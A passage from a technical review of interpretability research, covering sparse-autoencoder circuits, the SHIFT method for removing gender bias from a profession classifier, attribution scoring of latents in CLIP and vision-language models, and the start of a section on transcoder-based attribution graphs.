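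This comparison favors the latents in two ways. First, each error term counts as one component, even though it is a whole vector, 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms from the circuits, performance fell sharply and never reached its former maximum. Removing only the attention and MLP error terms did less harm. Second, the neurons were a weak baseline, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. The later comparison by Arora and colleagues used MLP neurons instead and found no such gap.

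The tests also excluded the first third of each circuit, because components there mostly handle particular words and the test sentences used different words from those Marks and colleagues had used to find the circuits.

Small circuits are at least interpretable. One circuit, for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", had 86 components. Some of its latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others promoted matching verb forms. The circuit also used latents that detect clause boundaries to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it. The circuit for subjects followed by a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of its latents with this one. However, the 86-component circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's behaviour.

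Marks and colleagues also computed circuits for thousands of behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They used an algorithm to group passages in which the model seemed to be doing similar things internally, then ran the same procedure on each group. The circuit for one group, in which the model continued numbered sequences, contained some latents that increment numbers in general and others that detect one specific repeated pattern, such as "A3 … A". The behaviour therefore involved at least two mechanisms, though it had looked like one. They had no good way to evaluate these automatic circuits.

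### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Using latent scores to repair a model is a stronger test of them. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) for cases where a spurious feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Because the training data can't separate that feature from the intended signal, a person has to look inside the model and decide which one it should use.

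They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear one that read Pythia-70M's next-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. SHIFT then had four steps:

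1. Marks and colleagues scored the latents by how much setting each to zero would change the classifier's loss on the training biographies. The resulting circuit had 67 latents.
2. A person looked at the texts on which each latent was most active and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 latents to zero and left the classifier's weights alone.
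4. Optionally, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with the 55 latents still ablated.

One of the ablated latents was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". A latent that was active on "nurse" and "RN" was not ablated. The person choosing which latents to ablate had no labels that separated gender from profession, but had other texts to read.

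The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
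| 55 latents, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and with retraining it performed almost as well as the oracle, which was trained on biographies where gender did not predict the label. The retraining result is informative because gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the new classifier could have relied on gender again if the ablation had left a usable trace of it.

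Marks and colleagues meant to run SHIFT on neurons as well, but gave up because a person could interpret almost none of them. When they asked machine learning researchers to rate interpretability from 0 to 100, the top latents for this task averaged 81.5 and the top neurons 36.0. Instead, they ablated the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. This method used labels that were unavailable to SHIFT, but it still performed much worse.

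Choosing 55 latents with those labels matched SHIFT's accuracy on profession, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Human judgement evidently improved on ranking latents by their effect on gender, perhaps because it kept latents that carry information about both gender and profession.

Concept bottleneck probing needs a different kind of human help, a researcher's list of words that ought to matter. Here the list has 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier's only input is how similar each biography is to each word.

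### Deleting the words instead

A few words convey most of the gender information in these biographies. The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that ten of the 55 latents came from the SAE on the word embeddings, where the model has not yet combined any words. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, close to SHIFT's results without retraining. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

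The post then tested a method without an SAE, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a linear classifier on the biased set. Using layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than retrained SHIFT. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, it reached only 86.5%. Word deletion therefore beats SHIFT only if the researcher may also choose the layer, which is a small allowance for such a simple method.

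A reply to the post accepts the criticism and adds that SHIFT may work here only because ablating these latents amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. The reply also notes that SHIFT can expose a spurious feature nobody had noticed, whereas a researcher has to know about gender before deleting "she". Bias in Bios can't test this advantage properly because everyone who uses it already knows that the spurious feature is gender.

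### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. They score each latent by

(vᵢ · p)(average activation on one class − average activation on the other)

where p holds the weights of the linear classifier. The first factor is how strongly the latent's direction pushes the classifier, and the second discounts latents that are equally active on both classes. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then takes the human's place and judges which of the top latents are unrelated to profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. It tended to overlook real connections.

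The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

By this measure, Marks and colleagues' result without retraining is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues ablated up to 50 latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored the standard ReLU design. The best ones had 20 to 100 latents active at a time. A single TopK SAE could do well, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed SAEs throughout the model.

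However, the score depends heavily on the set-up. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs, since separately trained SAEs can learn different latents. They then ablated the 20 latents most related to gender. Their best ensemble scored 0.066 for professors and nurses, and 0.013 for architects and journalists. Their ReLU SAEs, for one layer of Pythia-70M, were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 2 billion for Marks and colleagues' SAEs. An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents will score badly if the test ablates only 20.

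### Training the SAE on similar texts

Muhamed and colleagues tried to improve the latents themselves. They retrieved 8 million tokens of text similar to five biographies and continued training the SAEs on it. The specialised SAEs had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the ordinary ones. The classifier was not retrained, but its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 88.5% to 90.2%, and its accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%.

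The specialised SAEs probably don't account for all of that second gain. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced set to choose the latents, and tuned how many to ablate, from 1 to 200. Their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with a human judge and no such labels. After retraining, the two kinds of SAE scored within half a point of each other.

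A second experiment is more convincing. When Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary SAEs to an eighth of their latents, accuracy on the worst group dropped to 48.6%. Continued training of the small SAEs on the retrieved text brought accuracy back up to 78.8%. Specialised training therefore seems most useful when an SAE is too small to have learned the relevant latents.

### Where simpler methods now win

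*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) compared SHIFT with several alternatives on larger models. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear classifier directly to the latents of one layer, with a penalty that keeps most of the classifier's weights at zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero. Sparse probing also trains a linear classifier, but on only a small number of latents.

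| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
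| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Without retraining, SHIFT performs much worse than both kinds of probing on both Gemma models. It outperformed them on Pythia-70M, where sparse probing reached 84.0%. The ablation did remove gender, since SHIFT's gender accuracy was 51.6% on the smaller Gemma model and 52.8% on the larger, but the classifier's weights still suited the biased signal. Retraining fixed this, so the information about profession must have survived the ablation.

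Retrained SHIFT beats both probing methods on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, it leads them by about a point on profession but is slightly behind on the worst group. Retrained CircuitLasso beats retrained SHIFT on profession by about a point in all three models, though it is marginally worse on Pythia-70M's worst group.

CircuitLasso's clearer advantage is speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends reading latents. It needs no gradients through the language model, because its classifier takes the latents directly as input and each weight gives a latent's effect on the decision. This also keeps the error term out of the classifier, so gender information that the SAE failed to capture can't affect the decision. SHIFT turns the remaining latents back into an activation and lacks this protection.

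The retrained methods differ too little to rank with much confidence. Both already match or exceed the oracle on at least one measure in each Gemma model, so it is hard to show with Bias in Bios that any new method is better.

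## Attribution patching in CLIP and other vision-language models, 2025 to 2026

Outside a benchmark like Bias in Bios, a model could depend on a cue that nobody has thought to check, such as a background, a watermark or a colour cast in a photograph. Dreyer and colleagues used attribution patching to search for such cues in CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text. They found more than 220 cases where CLIP relied on an unexpected cue. They also showed that the logit lens, a popular way to judge what a latent does, can miss a latent's effect completely.

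### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. If z is the image's vector and t is the text's, the model's output is the cosine of the angle between them:

y = (z · t) / (‖z‖ ‖t‖)

During training, the two encoders learn to give matching images and captions a high similarity. This lets CLIP classify images without further training (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*). A researcher puts each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and the predicted class is the one whose text is most similar to the image. Alternatively, a researcher can ignore the text encoder and train a linear classifier on the image vectors, as was done for the skin-lesion classifier.

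The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are image patches plus a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, CLIP takes the class token's vector x, rescales it with LayerNorm, and multiplies it by a matrix to get z.

Dreyer and colleagues applied TopK SAEs to this last class token. Each SAE had 30,000 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, and was trained on ImageNet photographs. Attribution patching is easy here because there are no attention heads or neurons between a latent and the similarity score, and the only nonlinear steps are the LayerNorm and the division by the vectors' lengths. However, the attribution scores don't show how earlier layers computed the latents.

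### Correcting the logit lens

The logit lens scores a latent using only its direction. In CLIP, it passes the direction vⱼ through the LayerNorm and projection matrix as if it were the image's entire representation. The score, Lⱼ, is the cosine between the result and the text's vector. A latent for stripes therefore gets the same score for "zebra" whether the photograph is full of stripes or has none.

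Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate how far the similarity would fall if the latent's activation fⱼ were zero:

score of latent j = fⱼ × ∂y/∂fⱼ ≈ y − y(with fⱼ = 0)

A positive score means that the latent raises the similarity. If one neglects a small constant in the LayerNorm, the score works out as

fⱼ × ∂y/∂fⱼ = fⱼ cⱼ (Lⱼ − y Aⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the cosine between the latent's projected direction and the image's vector z, and cⱼ is a positive factor that compares their lengths. The score grows with the latent's activation and includes a correction term, y Aⱼ. The correction is needed because the similarity depends only on z's direction, so adding more of what the image already contains makes z longer without turning it towards the text.

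A case with two latents shows how much this can matter. Leave out the LayerNorm and the matrix, and suppose that the latents' directions have length one and are at right angles. Their activations are 3 and 4, so z has length 5. The text points along the first latent's direction, which makes the similarity 3/5, or 0.6. For the second latent, L is 0, A is 4/5 and c is 1/5, so its score is

4 × 1/5 × (0 − 0.6 × 0.8) = −0.384

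| Measure | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 |
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × logit lens | 3 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Fall in similarity after ablation | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The logit lens shows no relation between the second latent and the text. But ablating this latent raises the image-text similarity from 0.6 to 1, because the remaining image vector points in exactly the same direction as the text vector. The gradient score predicts a rise of 0.384, close to the actual 0.4.

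It is less accurate for the first latent, underestimating its effect by about a third. If only the first latent were active in an image, the similarity would be 1 and would depend entirely on that latent, but the gradient score would be 0. The cause is saturation, as in the min(x, 1) example.

The two gradient scores in the table cancel because doubling every activation leaves the angle between image and text unchanged. The scores for one image must therefore add up to zero, once the SAE's constant vector and error term are included. They show which latents move the image towards the text and which move it away, but unlike the scores from integrated gradients, they are not shares of the output.

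### Deleting and inserting latents

Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, with the class name as the text. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-scoring latents to zero one after another and measured how quickly the similarity fell. In the insertion test, they began with every latent at zero and restored the highest-scoring ones first. A good method should make the similarity fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

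Random order did worst. Ranking latents by activation alone was also unreliable. In the two largest CLIP models, deleting or inserting the first latent had an unexpected effect, apparently because the most active latent contributed little to the similarity or even lowered it, like the second latent in the table. The logit lens did better than activation alone, but ignoring how active each latent was made its ranking worse.

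Multiplying the logit lens by the activation removed most of that disadvantage. The product did about as well as activation × gradient and integrated gradients on deletion, but often did worse on insertion. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that alignment and interactions between latents, which the correction term captures, matter more when only a few latents are present. The deletion test probably understates the value of that term because it removes only the highest-scoring latents, while the logit lens makes its worst errors on latents that lower the similarity.

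Integrated gradients generally did best when many latents were deleted, but with ten steps it took about ten times as much computation as the faster score, which seems good enough for searching thousands of images.

They also tried using one ranking for a whole class. Averaging scores over images of that class worked, but averaging over 500 random images did much worse, because an average over unrelated images mostly reflects what is in those images. With the random images, the plain logit lens beat every other method, so it is useful when a researcher has a text but no suitable images.

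### Labels and the latents that don't fit them

A high score is of little use without some idea of what the latent responds to. To label a latent, Dreyer and colleagues collected the images on which it was most active and averaged their vectors from a second, smaller CLIP model. They then compared this average vector, z̄, with the vector of each candidate label:

match with label t = cos(z̄, t) − cos(z̄, empty text)

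Subtracting the similarity to an empty text corrects for images that have high similarity to any text. The latent's label is the best match among the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

In one large CLIP model, 17,455 latents were active often enough to study. Most were hard to interpret, meaning that the images that activated them most did not look much alike. Latents with higher peak activations were usually easier to interpret (correlation 0.75). Because activation is a factor in the attribution score, the latents that matter most also tend to be the easiest to interpret. Latents that were active on more images were also easier to interpret, which counts against the common assumption that sparser latents are more interpretable.

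The SAE's latents covered 5,363 different labels. A standard statistical method for finding directions, principal component analysis, gave fewer than 500.

The first of the two detection rules selects latents with a high score and a poor match to every expected label. Dreyer and colleagues used activation instead of the score in their own search, so that it would not depend on any particular text, and kept latents whose activation averaged above 3.0 on each latent's top 20 images. They found latents for clip art, video-game renderings, US states, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". These results call for caution, because the deletion tests suggest that a very active latent may have little effect on the output.

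### Cranes, Egyptian cats and writing in the image

The second rule looks for latents that matter more than usual. For each class and latent, it takes the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the latent's score over ordinary images of the class. On a new image it computes

z-score = (score − μ) / σ

and flags the latent if the result is above 3. Suppose that a latent for building machinery has an average score of 0.001 for the text "crane" on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On a photograph of a construction site its score is 0.021, so the z-score is 10. CLIP has matched the text for a reason that doesn't apply to the birds.

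Interpreting a z-score as a probability usually assumes a normal distribution, which is unlikely for a latent that is off in most images. A threshold of 3 is therefore better used to select cases for inspection than to estimate how probable they are.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the rule to a fifth of ImageNet's training images. For each class, they took images from other classes that were about as similar to the class name as the class's own images, and flagged the latents responsible for that similarity. They inspected the flagged latents by hand and sorted them into four kinds of failure: ambiguous words like "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious features.

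The AUROC measures how serious the failures were. It is the probability that a real member of the class gets a higher similarity than a misleading image. The table gives the number of failures of each kind and the change in AUROC from improving the text. A template adds phrases like "an image of a". The full class name includes the words after the comma in ImageNet's names.

| Failure | Cases found | Template | Full class name | Both |
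|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious features | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Longer names help most where the problem is the wording. For writing in the image, the effect of each change alone is less than two standard errors from zero, and only the combination is clearly better. Dreyer and colleagues think a longer text weakens the effect of a short word in the image. No wording helped with spurious features, presumably because the problem is what CLIP has learned about images.

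Linear classifiers do not take the word "crane" as input, so ambiguity and writing in the image affected them much less than the text prompts. But they learn whatever separates the classes in their training images, and they were more vulnerable to spurious features. The choice of test images biases this comparison in both directions. The rule selected cases where text prompts failed, which favours the linear classifiers, while the spurious set also included 50 known artefacts of the dataset, which probably favours the text prompts. Larger CLIP models did better on all of these problems but still made errors.

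Another remedy is to suppress the latents. Writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. To prevent this, Joseph and colleagues set the latents that respond to writing to low values, and their defence outperformed the best earlier ones. Suppression worked best in the middle layers of the image encoder, which suggests that an analysis of the last class token may miss useful places to intervene.

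Joseph and colleagues also measured how many latents can change CLIP's output. They set one latent at a time to a very high value on every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Their measure is the sum of the squared changes, which is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten. Of 12,000 latents in a late layer, 1,322 exceeded 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A latent that scores below 0.1 may still have a high attribution score on ordinary photographs, because many latents could affect the output only in combination with others, and because such extreme activations never occur naturally.

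### The red tint in the melanoma classifier

In the skin-lesion study, Dreyer and colleagues applied the same scores to a linear classifier, where spurious features are the greater danger. They trained the classifier on image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions, using 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions.

Two of the latents with the most influence on the answer "not melanoma" responded to red and pink tints, which looked like artefacts of the background. These latents accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. To test whether the classifier depended on colour, the red channel of the test images was doubled, with values capped at the maximum.

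| | Original images | Reddened images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on melanomas | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy on other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The classifier missed twice as many melanomas and raised fewer false alarms. The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so anyone monitoring just that number could have overlooked the change.

Recolouring the photographs gives stronger evidence than ablating the latents would have, because it doesn't depend on the SAE. However, the recolouring affected the whole image, including the lesion, so it shows that the classifier used redness but not whether that redness was in the lesion or elsewhere in the image. The difference matters because some melanomas are red or pink, and in those the lesion's colour is real diagnostic evidence.

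To repair the classifier, they first found a direction for redness. They took lesions other than melanomas, averaged the image vectors where the red latent was strongly active (above 2.5) and where it was weakly active (below 1.0), and subtracted one average from the other. Then they retrained the classifier after shifting every image vector by a random amount along this direction u:

z′ = z + 0.5(p − 0.5)u, with p drawn at random between 0 and 1

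The random shifts make a classifier's outputs vary if it puts much weight on u. This raises its training error, so training reduces that weight. Reddening the images lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the original classifier. Larger random shifts made the new classifier even more stable.

Both tint latents became less influential, and the main one now counted as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues regard this as valid if the latent is responding to the lesion, but their scores can't show whether it is. Unlike SHIFT, the method doesn't need to delete a latent, so the classifier could still use colour to some extent.

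People still had to decide at several points what counted as an artefact. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a web tool that combines latent scores with steering. They interviewed eight experts about how they used the tool to debug CLIP and how they trusted it while doing so.

### Which parts of the image activate a latent

To determine whether a tint latent responds to the lesion or to the skin around it, we need to examine the latent's inputs. The usual method for latents on patch tokens is to highlight the patches where the latent is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that this can be misleading, because attention moves information between patches, so a latent can be active in one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. The method can't be used for latents on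 the class token, which has no location in the image.

CaFE uses attribution in its original form, but with the latent's activation as the output metric instead of a class score. It scores each image patch by how much the patch contributed to that activation, and the patches with high scores make up the latent's effective receptive field. The paper computes these scores with plain gradients, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention.

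One latent, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, and nothing in that patch showed why. CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

Han and colleagues checked the scores by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by CaFE restored the latent's activation much faster than the patches where the latent was most active, and AttnLRP was the best of the four scoring methods. CaFE had a small advantage even for latents that were active where one would expect. A blank image with a few patches added is unlike any normal photograph, but this limitation applies to every method compared.

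They also inspected 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the most active patches and the effective receptive field were rare before layer 9, and those few involved the class token. At layer 22, mismatches affected about 14% of latents, typically ones for abstract or composite ideas like "three" or "knight in armour". The judgement was subjective, so the percentage is approximate. The simple method still seems to locate the right image region for most latents, but mismatches are common enough in late layers that researchers should check before naming a latent after what its most active patches show.

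### Visual cues that a language model leaves unused

Many systems that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, pass CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that changing CLIP's latents alters LLaVA's answers, even though its language model is unchanged. When such a system makes a mistake, the vision encoder may have missed something, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder found.

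Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, built an interactive tool for telling these apart. It applies an SAE with 32,768 latents to the vision encoder and ranks the latents for each word of the answer. The rank depends on how active a latent is on the patches that the word attends to:

rank score = Σ over patches (attention to the patch × latent's activation there)

Suppose an image has four patches, and a word's attention weights are 0.7 on the first patch and 0.1 on each of the others. A latent for gloves has an activation of 2 on the first patch and 0 on the others, and a latent for walls has an activation of 0 on the first patch and 1.5 on each of the others. The wall latent has the higher average activation, 1.125 compared with 0.5, but weighting the activations by attention gives 1.4 for gloves and 0.45 for walls.

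This score uses neither gradients nor interventions, so it shows what was available to the language model, not what affected the answer. To test what did, users can set latents to other values in the tool. Several latents may represent the same idea, so the tool groups latents that are active for the same words and lets users ablate a whole group. In one generated caption, ablating any one of four groups removed only the matching part of the description.

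Lim and colleagues describe three errors of LLaVA-Next-8B:

- Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model chose the surface. It had attended to the hand, and latents for gloves were active. When the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", the answer was correct.
- Asked whether an elderly person was sitting or standing, the model answered "sitting". The person had a walking frame, and latents for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Ablating them changed the answer to "standing".
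- Shown the drawing that can be either a duck or a rabbit, the model described a duck. Rabbit latents were active as well, and when the researchers ablated the duck latents and amplified the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit.

The second case is the most convincing, because the only change was to remove the suspected cue. In the first, the new question suggested a mitten on the hand, so the correct answer doesn't prove that the model had failed to connect "hand" with "glove". In the third, amplifying a rabbit latent might well produce the answer "rabbit" for any drawing. Knowing whether ablating the duck latents was enough would be more informative. All three are single examples, and the tool doesn't trace the visual information once it is inside the language model.

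### Tracing spatial latents to attention heads

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model changes when it learns to take images. They used model diffing, which compares a model before and after some stage of training. They started with an SAE for the original language model and continued training the SAE on activations from the multimodal one. Most latents barely changed. The latents whose directions turned the most were candidates for what the model had learned about images.

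To find latents for spatial relations such as "above" or "left of", they applied four conditions:

1. The latent's direction is among the 25% that turned the most.
2. The latent is active when the model receives images.
3. It is active more often on questions about spatial relations than on general questions about images.
4. It stays active when a neutral instruction, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", replaces the question.

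In LLaVA-MORE, an 8-billion-parameter model, 711 of about a million latents met all four criteria. The researchers then removed one latent's direction at a time from the activations of every text token, at every layer, and tested the model on yes-or-no questions about the corresponding relation. Removing one of the ten strongest latents lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points in LLaVA-MORE and 12.3 in PaliGemma 2. Accuracy on general questions hardly changed, and removing random latents in PaliGemma 2 had an average effect of only half a point.

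The first two conditions were essential. Without them, removal in PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by about 15 points and general accuracy by about 25, so it damaged the model overall. Removing a direction everywhere is a broader change than setting one latent to zero, because it also deletes anything else that lies along that direction.

Whether these latents carry information from the image is less certain. When Batra and colleagues kept the text and replaced the image with plain grey, the activations of the spatial latents fell by only 8.3%, compared with 36.8% for latents that respond to writing. They take this as evidence that the latents depend on image content, and it does show some dependence. But most of a typical spatial latent's activation must come from the text or from the mere presence of an image.

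Attribution patching then served to find the attention heads that feed each spatial latent. The output metric was the projection of the residual stream onto the latent's direction, added up over the text tokens after the image:

m = Σₜ hₜ · v

The latent's own activation would have been a poor metric, because a TopK or JumpReLU latent has a gradient of zero when it is off. For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced every image token with the average image token from 256 other examples. They averaged the absolute values of each head's scores over the 100 examples on which the latent was most active, once with gradients from the clean run and once with those from the corrupted run.

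| Latent in LLaVA-MORE | Top heads, clean gradients | Top heads, corrupted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| "In front of", layer 15 | L13H1, L12H12, L13H18 | L13H18, L5H17, L13H1 |
| "At the back of", layer 20 | L12H12, L13H18, L13H1 | L13H1, L13H18, L14H31 |
| "Above", layer 7 | L5H17, L6H5, L0H31 | L5H17, L2H5, L2H6 |

For the two later latents, both sets of gradients put L13H1 (head 1 in layer 13) and L13H18 in the top three, which suggests that curvature doesn't determine the ranking. The latent for "above" is in layer 7, too early for those heads to affect it, and its two lists share only L5H17.

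On questions about one thing being on top of another, L13H1 attended to the relevant objects, while the lowest-ranked heads did not attend to anything in particular. This fits the scores, but exact patching of the top heads would have been a stronger test. The corruption replaces the whole image, which removes the objects' identities as well as their positions, so a head that only recognises a table could score highly. Pairs of images that differ in one property, like those in Golovanevsky and colleagues' patching study, would test for spatial information more directly. Because the scores are absolute values, they also don't show whether a head strengthens or weakens the latent.

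Steering with a single latent had a more modest effect. In PaliGemma 2, adding one spatial latent's direction raised accuracy on spatial questions by 2.6 percentage points. A standard steering vector, made by subtracting average activations on wrong answers from those on right ones, raised it by 9.0 points, and combining such vectors at several layers with the latent's direction raised it by 12.6. Spatial answers evidently need these latents, since removing one does real harm, but strengthening one does little to replace the rest of the computation.

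### Scoring image patches through the language model

Activation × gradient can also score image patches in a model that generates text. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) computed the score for every latent in every layer of Gemma 3-4B, using the logit of one caption word as the output metric, and then summed the scores at each image patch. They compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar small networks that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

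In their examples, removing the ten patches with the highest transcoder scores lowered the probability of the word more than removing the ten that the SAEs picked. As a control, they paired questions like "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. The method still produced a top ten, but removing those patches had almost no effect on the answer. A ranking of patches is therefore not enough to show that the model used the image, and ablation is needed to test whether it did.

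They then linked the latents into paths from image to word and tested whether the shape of the paths could reveal hallucinations, meaning answers that the image doesn't support. A simple classifier using five measurements of each set of paths, such as how many token positions they spanned, reached an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers. Random guessing scored 0.55 on the same answers instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests how noisy such a small test is.

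## Attribution graphs between latents, and the return to neurons, 2025 to 2026

Tracing a path of latents from input to output is easiest if each latent's value is a simple sum of the effects of earlier ones. SAE latents don't have this property, because a nonlinear MLP block lies between a latent in one layer and a latent in the next. The effect of one latent on another therefore depends on whatever else is in the residual stream. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by replacing the MLP blocks, and called the resulting maps attribution graphs. Studies from 2026 tested how well these graphs predict the effects of interventions, and whether tracing needs learned latents.

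### Replacing the MLP blocks

An SAE only describes an activation, but a transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP block, so its latents can take the place of the block's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

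ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) holds the activations of the latents in layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ. With an ordinary transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers may need a new latent in each. A single cross-layer latent can cover all ten, which makes the paths shorter.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text.

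Agreement on half the prompts is too low to explain a particular answer. For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model and trace that:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze two things at the values they had in that run: the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model divides when it rescales the residual stream.
2. They add a fixed error term to each reconstructed MLP output to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original.
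3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens, and compute the direct effect of each node on each later one.
4. They prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the logits. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the groups by intervening on the original model.

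A latent's pre-activation is the number it has before the selection rule decides whether it is active. For a source latent s and a target latent t,

edge from s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the change in t's pre-activation for each unit of s, added up over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 2 and w is 0.5, the edge is 1. Nothing between the two latents is nonlinear any more, so a latent's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation. In attribution patching, the same product is only an estimate. Here it is exact, but exact for the local replacement model, which could produce the same output by a different mechanism.

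### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

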